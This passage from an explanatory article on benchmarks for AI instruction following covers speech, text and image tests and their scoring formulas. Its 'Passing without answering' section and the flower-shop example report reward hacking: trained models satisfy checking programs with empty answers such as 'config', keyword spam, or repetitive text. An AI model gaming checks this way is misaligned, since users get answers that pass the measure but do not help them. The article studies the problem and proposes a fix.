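| GPT-5 Mini, blogs | 83.2 | 40.1 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3 8B, news | 31.2 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

For GPT-5 Mini in news, the score is 49.5 points lower for the summary than for the full article, and 41.7 points lower when the model writes a short article from the start. So length alone could explain about five-sixths of the drop in news, and nearly all of it in blogs. For Llama-3 8B in news, length explains only about 40% of the drop, so the claim that the model complies only superficially is more convincing there. But the rest of the drop isn't clear evidence of superficial compliance, because a model writing a short article is told which points it has to keep, and the summariser isn't.

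The summary scores also depend heavily on the judge. The judges were told to fail any requirement that the text only implied, and summaries imply a great deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the news articles, two judge models gave the full versions similar scores, 89.4% and 89.9%, but gave the summaries of the same articles 26.9% and 7.5%.

A simple control would be to check the summary of a professional reporter's article against the requirements that came from that article. If the summary also failed half of them, failing would not be evidence of superficial writing. Sharma and colleagues report no such test.

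Comparisons between models are more informative, because every model faces the same summariser. In a larger test with nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 89.6% of the single-article news requirements and GPT-5 Mini met 79.0%. After the summary, Claude's score fell to 15.9% and GPT-5 Mini's to 30.6%, and both of the benchmark's judges put GPT-5 Mini ahead. The two models evidently put the required material in different places, but this may not reflect a difference in understanding. Subject also has a large effect. Across all the models, 28% of the requirements met in news articles survived the summary, compared with 63% in blogs. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of facts in news.

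### Writing instructions forwards

The alternative is to decide what to test and then write instructions for it. Chen and colleagues built the speech benchmark MINT-Bench this way, starting with ten attributes. Age, gender, pitch and texture describe the voice itself, while speed, volume, emotion, accent, personality and tone describe the speaking style. Each attribute has a fixed list of values, such as five levels of speed or twelve textures, including "smoky" and "nasal".

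They then sorted the possible tests by difficulty. *Easy* items set one or two attributes. *Hard* items combine three or more, change an attribute partway through, hide one emotion beneath another, include conflicting cues, or describe a character or scene. *Special* items require stutters, strained or breathless voices, or sounds such as coughs. Every category has a quota. The detailed list for English and Chinese has 890 items: 458 easy, 324 hard and 108 special.

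Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test items for each category in two steps, first a structured plan and then the wording. In one plan, the emotion goes from thoughtful to angry, the speed from slow to fast and the volume from quiet to very loud, and the text must be long enough to fit the change. In the resulting item, the speaker grows louder and angrier while explaining a clerical error. Planning first makes it harder for the model to drop an attribute or add one that nobody asked for.

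The plan also has to use spoken text that doesn't suggest the requested delivery. A system told to sound angry while reading "I'm furious with you" may sound angry because of the words, even if it ignores the instruction. So Gemini's prompts forbid obviously angry words for an angry voice and childish topics for a child's voice. When the speaker has to cough, the text must not be about illness. One such text is a dry sentence about how scholars interpret a historical document.

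The words can mislead the judge as well. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) asked models and people which of two recordings better fitted a style such as whispering, or whether they tied. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.8% of the time when both recordings had the same words, but only 36.6% when the words differed, where guessing would score 33.3%. People scored about 86% and 85%. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness with neutral sentences spoken emotionally. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right emotion from the audio only 34.9% of the time. MINT-Bench uses a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may be better at this, but these results show why the spoken text should be neutral.

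Gemini wrote each item and also filled in the field that records whether the text leaks the target, and nobody independent checked its answers. The sample form in its prompt already has "false" in that field. One published item asks for a young child's voice with the text "Can I have a glass of juice, please?" An adult could say this too, but a system that ignored the instruction might still guess from the text that the speaker is a child.

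### How MINT-Bench turns recordings into a score

The scoring has three stages. A speech recogniser first checks the words, and a recording passes if its word error rate is below a limit for that language. The pass rate is *p*:

*p* = recordings below the limit / recordings checked

The check leaves out accents and special items. Gemini then grades each recording on how well it follows the instruction, with a score *s* of 1 (bad), 2 (partial) or 3 (good). Only recordings that score 3 can receive the two bonus points of the last stage, *b*₁ for sounding natural and *b*₂ for being expressive.

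Instruction score = *p* × average of *s*

Final score = *p* × average of (*s* + *b*₁ + *b*₂)

Suppose a system makes 100 recordings, and 90% of those checked pass the word test. If 50 recordings get a 3, 30 get a 2 and 20 get a 1, the average is 2.30 and the instruction score is 2.30 × 0.9 = 2.07. If 40 of the best 50 sound natural and 20 are expressive, the bonuses add (0.40 + 0.20) × 0.9 = 0.54, for a final score of 2.61 out of 5. A system that pronounces every word correctly but ignores every instruction still gets 1 point, so 2.61 is less impressive than it looks.

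Chen and colleagues set each language's limit for the word check by averaging the tested systems' error rates, after removing the highest and the lowest. The English limit is 3.63%, so a single error is enough to fail a text of fewer than 28 words. In Korean, several systems could hardly speak the language, and their errors raised the limit to 46.71%, so a recording with almost half of its words wrong can pass. Scores in different languages are therefore hard to compare, and adding a few bad systems to the test would make the check more lenient for every system.

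### Are the hard items harder?

Chen and colleagues publish final scores for 13 categories. The English averages below weight these scores by the number of items in each category. The last two columns each show a single category, one from the hard group and one from the special group.

| System | Easy | Hard | Special | Change partway through | Stuttering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.60 | 3.54 | 2.55 |
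| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 3.22 | 3.33 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-TTS (open) | 3.11 | 2.90 | 2.28 | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| MiniMax-Speech-2.7 | 2.82 | 2.75 | 1.18 | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini-TTS | 2.23 | 2.04 | 2.09 | 2.24 | 1.30 |

On these averages, scores drop only slightly from easy to hard items, though Chen and colleagues describe the drop as clear. ElevenLabs does slightly better on the hard items because it is good at scenes and characters. The number of attributes seems to matter less than the kind of control an item requires. Three of the five systems do much worse when the voice has to change partway through, and none does well at stuttering. MiniMax scores exactly 1.00 on stuttering, the score for failing every item. But there are only 20 stuttering items, so small differences in that column mean little.

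In Chinese, Qwen3-TTS had the highest overall score, 3.12 against 2.95 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it was well behind in English.

### Agreement between the judge and listeners

Chen and colleagues had native speakers grade recordings from four of the systems, with 30 people each for English and Chinese and 10 for each of the other eight languages. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares how two raters rank the same recordings, where 100 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between people ranged from 69 in Chinese to 79 in Japanese. The correlation between the judge model and the people's average grades ranged from 67 to 77, and was always one to three points lower than the correlation between people.

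This comparison favours the judge model, because its grades were compared with the average of many listeners, while people's grades were compared with each other. Individual quirks cancel out in an average, so anyone's grades will match the average better than they match another individual's. In English, the correlation was 77 between two people and 75 between the judge and the average. One more listener of the same quality would have a correlation of roughly 85 with the average of the others.

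The choice of recordings also made agreement easier. The four systems range from the best in the test to one of the weaker ones, so a judge can get much of the order right just by recognising which recordings come from the best system. Chen and colleagues also left out recordings that failed the word check. A correlation compares only the order, so it wouldn't reveal whether a judge is consistently stricter or more generous than people.

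### Comparing the two routes

Reverse annotation produces more realistic combinations of attributes. Some of MINT-Bench's easy items pair attributes at random, and its conflicting items include a playful, childlike tone for commands full of authority. An actor might get such a direction, but most users wouldn't write it. The instructions themselves may not be more realistic, however. A model writes them with either method, and Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that a model that can see the finished work includes details no user would know.

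*SEQUOR* takes a third approach, collecting requirements that people typed in a set of a million chatbot conversations from 2023. The individual requirements are therefore realistic, but the combinations are not, because the benchmark attaches the requirements to invented tasks. It also leaves out requirements about content, which were harder to extract, and any that suit only some tasks, such as including a Python function. The remaining requirements are mostly about style, format, wording and length.

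Forward construction gives much better control over coverage. MINT-Bench has items on stuttering because a designer put stuttering on the list. InstructTTSEval's filters kept only agitated and forceful speech, so adding more film would not supply many calm narrators. But a designer's list also has gaps, and a corpus can contain things that no designer thought of. Chen and colleagues name long recordings, dialogue and switching between languages as missing from their list.

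When an instruction is written from an existing article, its requirements can reveal the expected output. In speech, the text that the system reads aloud can reveal it too. Screenwriters write lines to suit the scene, so the words of a film clip often give away the emotion, and InstructTTSEval uses those words unchanged. Someone who writes the instruction before any recording exists can pair it with a neutral text instead.

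The clearest advantage of starting from a finished work is that it shows the instructions can be followed. No recording shows that a MINT-Bench item can be performed, so a low score on a conflicting item might mean that the demand makes no sense. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks feasibility for text tasks without a finished work. It removes the original requirements from requests in existing datasets and spreads new ones over a conversation of several turns. A strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, then gets up to eight tries at the final answer, and the task stays in the benchmark only if at least one try meets every requirement.

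This shows that the task is possible, but not that a model can do it reliably. A model that succeeds on one try in five has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. This is one reason the best system in the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed only 48.4% of the program-checked tasks in a single try, even though a strong model had solved them all.

The filter also left mostly tasks with only one requirement, and Xu and colleagues had to discard many of these to restore the balance. In the part of the benchmark that judge models score, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks, solved them for the filter and served as one of the three judges. It came first. It may be the best model tested, but the filter had removed any task that it failed eight times, so those tasks could not lower its score. A good writer might have managed some of the tasks that the filter removed, and a finished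 article or recording can prove that an instruction is possible before any model can follow it.

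## What can a program check, and what does it miss?

A short program is the cheapest way to check whether an output follows an instruction. It gives the same result every time it checks the same output, and it avoids the bias a judge model can have toward outputs that resemble its own.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues built the benchmark IFEval on this idea in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They thought that human ratings were slow and hard to reproduce, and that a judge model's ratings depended too much on its ability, so they tested only requirements that a program could check. IFEval has 25 types of these requirements, including word limits, required and forbidden keywords, a set number of bullet points, text entirely in capitals, and answers without commas.

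Zhou and colleagues made each test item by adding one to three random requirements to a simple request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked and edited every instruction by hand. This produced 541 instructions.

One prompt asks for the name of the person who built the first artificial ice rink, the location and the year, in fewer than 487 words. The paper's sample answer gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program checks only the word limit, so an answer with the wrong name would pass. Almost any answer would be shorter than 487 words anyway, so passing is weak evidence that the limit affected the model.

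### Strict and loose checks

Even a simple requirement has awkward cases. Zhou and colleagues use the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A basic program could check this in three steps:

1. Remove any blank space from the end of the output.
2. Take as many characters from the end as the phrase contains.
3. Compare them with the phrase, and pass the output only if they are identical.

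This *strict* check fails an email that has the right ending in bold type, because models mark bold text with asterisks, which change the characters. Most users would accept that email, so Zhou and colleagues also report a *loose* score. It applies the same check to the original output and to versions with the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. The output passes if any of the eight versions does.

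| End of the email | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| The exact phrase | Pass | Pass |
| The exact phrase in bold | Fail | Pass |
| The exact phrase, then "Hope this helps!" on a new line | Fail | Pass |
| "P.S. The cake was lovely" | Fail | Fail |

The loose check, by contrast, can pass outputs that break an instruction. Suppose the limit is 50 words and a model writes 60, with 12 of them in the first line. The output passes because it has only 48 words without that line, but the user still receives all 60.

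In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 met every requirement in 76.9% of the instructions under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one. Google's small PaLM 2 model scored 43.1% and 47.0%. Scores differed much more between the models than between the checks.

### Did models learn the skill or the test?

By 2025, even some very small models scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspect that developers had trained their models on IFEval's list of 25 instruction types. They point out that the report on one large model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes making training data from that list.

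IFBench, released in July 2025, has 58 new types of requirement. Some are based on ideas from people who use language models, and others were written to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. The test's 300 instructions combine these requirements with real user prompts, and people checked that each requirement suited its prompt.

| Skill | A requirement in IFEval | A requirement in IFBench |
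|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Use a given word a set number of times | Make a given word the second word and the second-to-last word |
| Length | Write at most a set number of words | Make each sentence a set number of words longer than the last |
| Format | Use an exact number of bullet points | Nest brackets at least five levels deep |
| Wording | Use no commas | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
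| Copying | Repeat the request, then answer it | Repeat the request with its first word changed, and don't answer it |

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned its particular requirements and couldn't apply the skill to others.

The gap between the two scores doesn't prove this, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requirements. Using only words whose length is a prime number is harder than avoiding commas, even for someone who has practised neither.

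One of their training experiments provides better evidence. They trained models on IFEval's own instruction types but varied the numbers. For example, they trained one model with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it with limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test's range. Both models were given the same test, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's numbers did about as well as those trained on the exact range, and often better.

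### Training on more types

Pyatkin and colleagues also tried to teach the general skill through reinforcement learning. The model wrote several outputs for each instruction, the checking programs gave each output a reward, and training made high-reward outputs more likely. They trained on IFEval's 25 instruction types and 29 new ones they wrote, which were separate from the 58 in the test.

They applied this to Tülu 3 8B, a small open model. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. The gains on IFBench varied widely between categories.

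| Tülu 3 8B on IFBench | Counting | Format | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.3% | 35.2% | 7.0% | 13.3% |
| After training | 53.1% | 64.3% | 48.1% | 36.7% |

Variety in the training data helped. As the researchers added more of IFEval's requirement types to their 29 new ones, scores rose on IFEval but changed less on IFBench. Training with up to five or six requirements per instruction also worked better than training with fewer, although no IFBench instruction has more than two.

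Some of the improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the model has partly been trained for the test. Several training types closely resemble test types. Both lists include an almost identically worded instruction to place a keyword at a given position in a given sentence. One training type requires a palindrome, and one test type requires ten. But many test types, such as the one requiring words of prime length, have no close match in the training list.

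The training also made the model's answers worse. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares general answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one published example, the model had to solve a maths problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer also had to be at least 972 words long, highlight at least six sections, use the word "interview" at least five times, and include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model repeated those five words in bold, over and over, and never mentioned a price.

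Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score to 30%, erasing about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench.

### Current scores

The highest scores on *IFBench Benchmark*, a results page from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, are now far above those of 2025. Grok 4.3 scores 83.3%, and Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 both score 82.9%. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers 294 questions five times. The firm runs the official checking code in loose mode and counts an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement.

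IFBench has 294 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the top three scores differ by roughly one question. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its overall index of model ability on 16 June because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well enough. A model can score high on IFBench without being among the best overall. MiniMax-M3, for example, scored 44 on the June index, while Claude Fable 5 led with 60.

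Better models probably account for much of the rise since 2025. But developers can also train models on requirements similar to IFBench's, because its requirement types and code are public, as IFEval's were.

### Passing without answering

The flower-shop output is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues investigated how common this is in program-checked tests. Their study is the source of DeepSeek V4 Pro's bare list of five numbers, which passed its check without explaining anything.

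Leading models answered IFBench requests with and without the added requirements, and three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each output answered the request. All the tested models did well on the request alone. Adding a requirement lowered their ratings, and the ratings tended to fall most for the models that met the most requirements.

Some of that loss may be unavoidable. The judges rated each output only as an answer to the request, so they may have marked it down for oddities that the requirement made necessary. If every word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet, even an excellent writer will produce a strange summary. DeepSeek's failure is different, because a good explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers.

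Yoon and colleagues then looked for signs that training causes the problem. They compared three pairs of models from OLMo 3, an open family whose developers have released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later version met more requirements but gave worse answers. This fits the explanation, but the training also covered other tasks, so the program-checked requirements may not be the only cause.

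A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Yoon and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3. They trained each Qwen3 model both with and without a reasoning step before the answer, for five set-ups in total. They used about 95,000 instructions with one to five requirements each, and the reward was the share of requirements the output met. On average, compliance on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

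In one test item, a user asks what a piece of code does and wants no word repeated more than five times. Before training, the model explained the function in three sentences, which passed the check and scored 7 out of 10 for quality. After training, it answered only "config", which also passed but scored 1 out of 10.

Across the five set-ups, quality fell by 2.05 points on items that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. Meeting the requirement might force some of that loss. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on items that the model passed both times. The requirement doesn't explain this second loss, because the model's earlier answers had met it with higher quality.

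All these quality ratings come from judge models, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge for the trained models. Judge models make errors, and if they rate longer answers higher, they may exaggerate the decline. The smallest Qwen3 model's answers shrank from an average of 485 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model writes) to 152. But a reader can tell without a judge model that "config" explains nothing.

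### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability, to explain what goes wrong. Let *x* be the request, *c* the requirements and *y* the output. An ideal model would choose the output with the highest probability given both the request and the requirements:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*c* | *x*)

The first factor, *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*), is the probability that the output meets the requirements. The second, *p*(*y* | *x*), is the probability of the output given the request alone. The denominator is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

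The program checks only the first factor. Both "config" and the three-sentence explanation meet the requirement, so they get the same reward. The second factor should distinguish them, because "config" is an unlikely response to someone who asks what a piece of code does. If the reward leaves out that factor, nothing in the reward favors the explanation during training.

The obvious repair is to reward likely outputs as well. Yoon and colleagues measure likelihood with a copy of the model from before training, which sees only the request. They take the logarithm of the probability of each token and average over the output:

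ℓ(*y*; *x*) = (1 / |*y*|) × Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

Here, |*y*| is the number of tokens, *y*ₜ is one token, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, and π is the probability that the original model assigns. The smallest Qwen3 model had an average of −1.50 before training, or a typical probability of about 22% per token. After training on the checker alone, the average fell to −5.91, or about 0.3% per token, so the new answers were very unusual responses to the request by the original model's standards.

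Averaging departs from Bayes' rule, which uses the probability of the whole output. That probability shrinks with every extra token, so "config" could easily score higher than a long explanation. Averaging removes this advantage for short outputs, but it means that Bayes' rule explains the idea behind the reward without justifying its exact form.

Text can also be likely without being good. When Yoon and colleagues directly rewarded a high average, the smallest Qwen3 model learned to earn the reward by repeating itself, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times. Its answers grew to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

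### How CALIF limits the reward

The proposed repair, CALIF, rewards answers whose likelihood falls within a normal range. Before training starts, the original model writes two answers to each instruction, one with the requirements and one without. Their average log-likelihoods, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, set the lower and upper limits. The checking program then gives its usual reward, and CALIF adjusts it:

- Below ℓ₀, the output keeps the checker's reward but gets no bonus, since it may be a worse answer than the original model would have given.
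- Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, the output gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one requirement.
- Above ℓ₁, the output gets nothing, because such predictable text is probably repetitive.

Suppose the limits for the question about the code are −1.6 and −1.0, and three outputs all meet the requirement.

| Output | Average log-likelihood | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "config" | −6.0 | 1.0 |
| A full explanation | −1.3 | 1.1 |
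| One phrase repeated many times | −0.3 | 0 |

The difference between 1.0 and 1.1 is small, but it can affect training because the method compares eight outputs for the same instruction with each other. When several pass the check, the bonus can decide which ones the model learns from. If the original model's answer with the requirements is more likely than its answer without them, the bonus has no range, and CALIF only removes the reward above ℓ₁.

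The table shows the averages over the five set-ups.

| | Compliance on IFBench | Quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Trained on the checker alone | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| Trained with CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

CALIF keeps quality at its original level but gains less than half as much compliance. Some of the compliance it gives up came from worthless answers like "config". With CALIF, quality fell by only 0.28 points on items that went from failing to passing.

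Both limits are necessary to preserve quality. Before training, the smallest Qwen3 model had 22.22% compliance and a quality score of 3.98. Training with both limits raised these to 28.78% and 4.01. Without the lower limit, compliance reached 43.00% but quality fell to 2.16. Without the upper limit, compliance was 30.67% and quality was 3.51.

This kind of training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, so a simpler option is to strengthen that penalty. When Yoon and colleagues raised it enough to restore the original quality, compliance was only 23.00%, so the model had learned almost nothing.

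They also tried giving the bonus to answers that a judge model rated highly. This usually produced better quality ratings than CALIF, though the judge used the same prompt in training as in the final evaluation. CALIF did better on most other measures and doesn't need a judge model during training.

CALIF also improved performance on requirements that no program had checked during training. Yoon and colleagues made 45 comparisons between a trained model and its original version on three other benchmarks, which cover matters such as meaning and usefulness. CALIF improved the score in 40 comparisons, while training on the checker alone did so in 14. That difference is large, although 40 out of 45 makes CALIF's advantage look more consistent than it is, because some of its gains are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

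These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. CALIF assumes that the original model already answers the request well, but these models often didn't, with an average quality of 4.51 out of 10. Larger models would test the method better because they give better answers to begin with and so have more quality to lose.

### When is a program the better checker?

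Programs can be both cheaper and more accurate than judge models at checking requirements that involve counting. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gave different checkers an instruction and two answers, one of which followed the instruction better. The table shows how often each checker picked the better answer. The paper's test set is also called IFBench but is unrelated to the benchmark above.

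| Checker | Length, format and keywords | Style and content |
|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| Judge model only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Programs for the first group, judge model for the second | 61.3% | 48.1% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the very low figures probably mean that ties counted as errors. The judge model was especially bad at checking length and keywords. A newer model may count better, but there is little reason to use one when a few lines of code can do the job.

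Peng and colleagues then used both kinds of checker to train an earlier version of Tülu 3. Its IFEval score rose from 68.4% to 84.5%, and its AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0. Pyatkin and colleagues' model had fallen from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, so the two models ended with almost the same score. The earlier version of Tülu 3 had more room to improve, so its gain doesn't show that adding requirements about style and content prevents such a drop.

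The main weakness of program checks is their narrow coverage. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the requirements people set have no simple test, and that the ones they test may seem "unnatural or contrived". Someone who asks for a tactful email to a colleague doesn't need a model that can write in words of prime length. That skill might reflect a general ability to keep track of conditions while writing, but an IFBench score alone can't show this.

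Some of IFBench's requirements are also hard to check without judgement, such as starting the answer with a verb or mentioning a certain number of people's names. If an answer begins with "March", the program has to determine whether the word is a command, a month or a surname, and it may get this wrong.

Program checks are still the best choice for requirements such as word limits, required keywords and file formats, where a user may need exact compliance. They can also catch small errors that a human reader would miss, such as a report ten words over its limit. But a pass rate should come with a separate measure of how well the outputs answer the request. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis and several model developers have reported only IFBench compliance as their measure of instruction following, and by that measure "config" counts as a success.

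## How are partly met instructions turned into a score?

Most instructions contain some requirements that a program can't check, and an output often meets some requirements and misses others. Researchers usually score such outputs with a *checklist* (many papers call it a "rubric"), which is a list of yes-or-no questions, one for each requirement. A person or a judge model answers the questions, and a formula combines the answers into a score.

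*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user is planning hikes in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States. The model has already suggested some trails, and the user wants a revised list. An expert wrote seven questions about the new reply, and the answers for one model are below.

| Question (shortened) | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the reply recommend five to eight hikes in the Ozarks? | Yes |
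| Is each trail's name a header in bold, italics and underlining? | No, only bold |
| Do one to three short paragraphs follow each header? | Yes |
| Do the hikes run from the shortest time to the longest? | Yes |
| Does each section end with the time the hike takes? | Yes |
| Are the times in the requested format? | Yes |
| Do new trails replace two of the earlier ones? | Yes |

The reply met six of the seven requirements, or 86%. But that figure depends on how the expert divided the instruction. With separate questions for bold, italics and underlining, the same reply would have met seven of nine requirements, or 78%.

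Checklist writers will divide the same instruction differently, and some will miss requirements. He et al. trained a model to write checklists and compared its questions with those written by experts. The model's F1 score, which falls when it misses an expert's question or adds one of its own, was 0.79 out of 1. If it made both kinds of error equally often, it missed about a fifth of the experts' questions.

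### The requirement-level and all-met scores

Suppose a benchmark has *N* instructions, and instruction *i* has *m*ᵢ requirements. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the output meets requirement *j* of instruction *i*, and 0 if it doesn't. The *requirement-level score* is the share of all single requirements that the outputs met:

Requirement-level score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *m*ᵢ

The *all-met score* is the share of instructions for which the output met every requirement:

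All-met score = (1 / *N*) × Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ₁ × *r*ᵢ₂ × … × *r*ᵢₘ)

The product is 1 only if every answer is yes, so the hiking reply adds nothing to the all-met score.

Papers use many names for these two scores. InFoBench, a 2024 benchmark, calls the requirement-level score the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio. FollowBench calls the all-met score the hard satisfaction rate. Its soft satisfaction rate is a variant of the requirement-level score that averages the share of requirements met in each instruction. The two versions can give different results when some instructions have more requirements than others. If a model meets both requirements of one instruction and five of the ten in another, it has met seven of twelve overall, or 58%, but its soft satisfaction rate is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%.

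FollowBench builds each instruction in five levels, adding one requirement at a time, and counts how many levels a model passes before its first failure. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the small open model Qwen3-4B averaged 3.18 levels when it reasoned before answering.

### How failures cluster

The requirement-level score doesn't determine the all-met score. Suppose a model writes 100 outputs for instructions with ten requirements each, and meets each requirement 95% of the time. It makes 50 errors in total, five for each requirement, and the all-met score depends on how those errors are spread over the outputs.

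| How the errors fall | Outputs with an error | All-met score |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 in the same five outputs | 5 | 95% |
| Independently of each other | About 40 | About 60% (0.95¹⁰) |
| Never two in the same output | 50 | 50% |

Errors tend to cluster because some instructions are harder than others. On the single-turn part of AdvancedIF, Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B met 77.8% of the requirements and fully satisfied 41.1% of the instructions. These instructions average 7.4 requirements each, so if errors were independent, the model would have fully satisfied only about 15% of them.

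The two scores can also respond differently to training, so reporting only the all-met score can hide a decline. When Yoon and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B with only a checking program as the reward, its requirement-level score on the same test fell from 70.4% to 65.6%. Its all-met score went from 27.7% to 28.4%, a change within the variation between runs.

Which score is better depends on how the output will be used. If another program will read it, one formatting error may make it useless, so the all-met score is more informative. If a person will edit the output as a draft, meeting nine of ten requirements is clearly better than meeting two, but both drafts get the same all-met score.

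The all-met score also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge model wrongly rejects 3% of met requirements, and these mistakes are independent, a perfect model would get a requirement-level score of 97% but an all-met score of only about 80% on lists of 7.4 questions.

### Averaging partial answers

Some judges give a number between 0 and 1 for each question instead of a yes or no, such as the probability that the requirement is met. Suppose an output scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 on four requirements. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by four, while the geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root:

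Arithmetic mean = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.775

Geometric mean = (1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.56

The geometric mean penalises a single bad failure much more than the arithmetic mean does. If the last score were 0, the geometric mean would be 0, while the arithmetic mean would still be 0.75. With only yes-or-no answers, the geometric mean for one output is the same as the all-met score: 1 if every requirement is met and 0 otherwise. Soft-TIFA, the scoring method of the image benchmark GenEval 2, uses graded answers instead.

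However, the geometric mean is overly sensitive to tiny differences near zero. Judge scores of 0.1 and 0.01 for the last requirement both mean that it was almost certainly missed, but changing the score from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the geometric mean from 0.56 to 0.32 and barely changes the arithmetic mean.

### What if the dog is missing?

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced question-based scoring for generated images. CLIPScore, the common automatic measure at the time, compared a whole image with its description and gave a single similarity value. Hu and colleagues instead had GPT-3 list the elements of the description and write two questions about each, one whose answer was "yes" and one whose answer was the element itself. A second language model answered the questions from the description alone, and they removed any question on which the two models disagreed. A visual question-answering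 model then answered the remaining questions about the generated image. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

The scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with human judgements, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. Each failed question also shows which element is missing from the image.

One of their examples is the description "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean." Six of the questions ask whether there is a dog, a beach and an ocean, and whether the dog is wet, standing and next to the ocean. If the image shows a beach with no dog, the last three questions have no useful answer. A model may still answer yes to them, so the score depends on how the benchmark treats these questions.

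| Treatment of the three questions about the missing dog | Score for an empty beach |
|---|---|
| Count the model's answers, if it says yes to all three | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Leave the questions out | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Count them as failed | 2 of 6 (33%) |

TIFA's formula counts whatever answers the model gives. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the dependent questions as failed. Its benchmark has 310 descriptions, averaging about 430 words, that people typed into a public site for comparing image generators. Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned each description into a checklist of about 30 questions.

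Gemini also recorded which questions depend on others. "A red cat sitting on a blue chair" should produce five questions, including whether there is a cat and whether there is a chair. The question about red depends on the cat, the question about blue depends on the chair, and the question about sitting depends on both. If an image shows a red cat on a blue sofa, the chair is missing, so the questions about blue and sitting fail automatically and the image scores two out of five. Without this rule, a judge might look at the sofa and accept "blue".

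Ban and colleagues tested eleven commercial systems, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The table compares the results for six of them with their scores on DPG-Bench and their ranks on the public site, where people vote for the image they prefer. DPG-Bench is an older benchmark with descriptions of about 70 words.

| System | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | Rank in public votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 85.5% | 97.0% | 3 |
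| Grok Imagine | 84.9% | 96.5% | 8 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 79.6% | 97.0% | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 78.7% | 95.6% | 29 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 60.9% | 94.7% | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 52.3% | 89.4% | 42 |

These scores count each requirement separately. A score that credited only images meeting every requirement would be nearly useless here, because with 30 questions per image and an 85.5% success rate, fewer than 1% of images would pass if errors were independent. In two examples from Ban and colleagues, the leading system failed about 17 of 74 questions and about 10 of 67.

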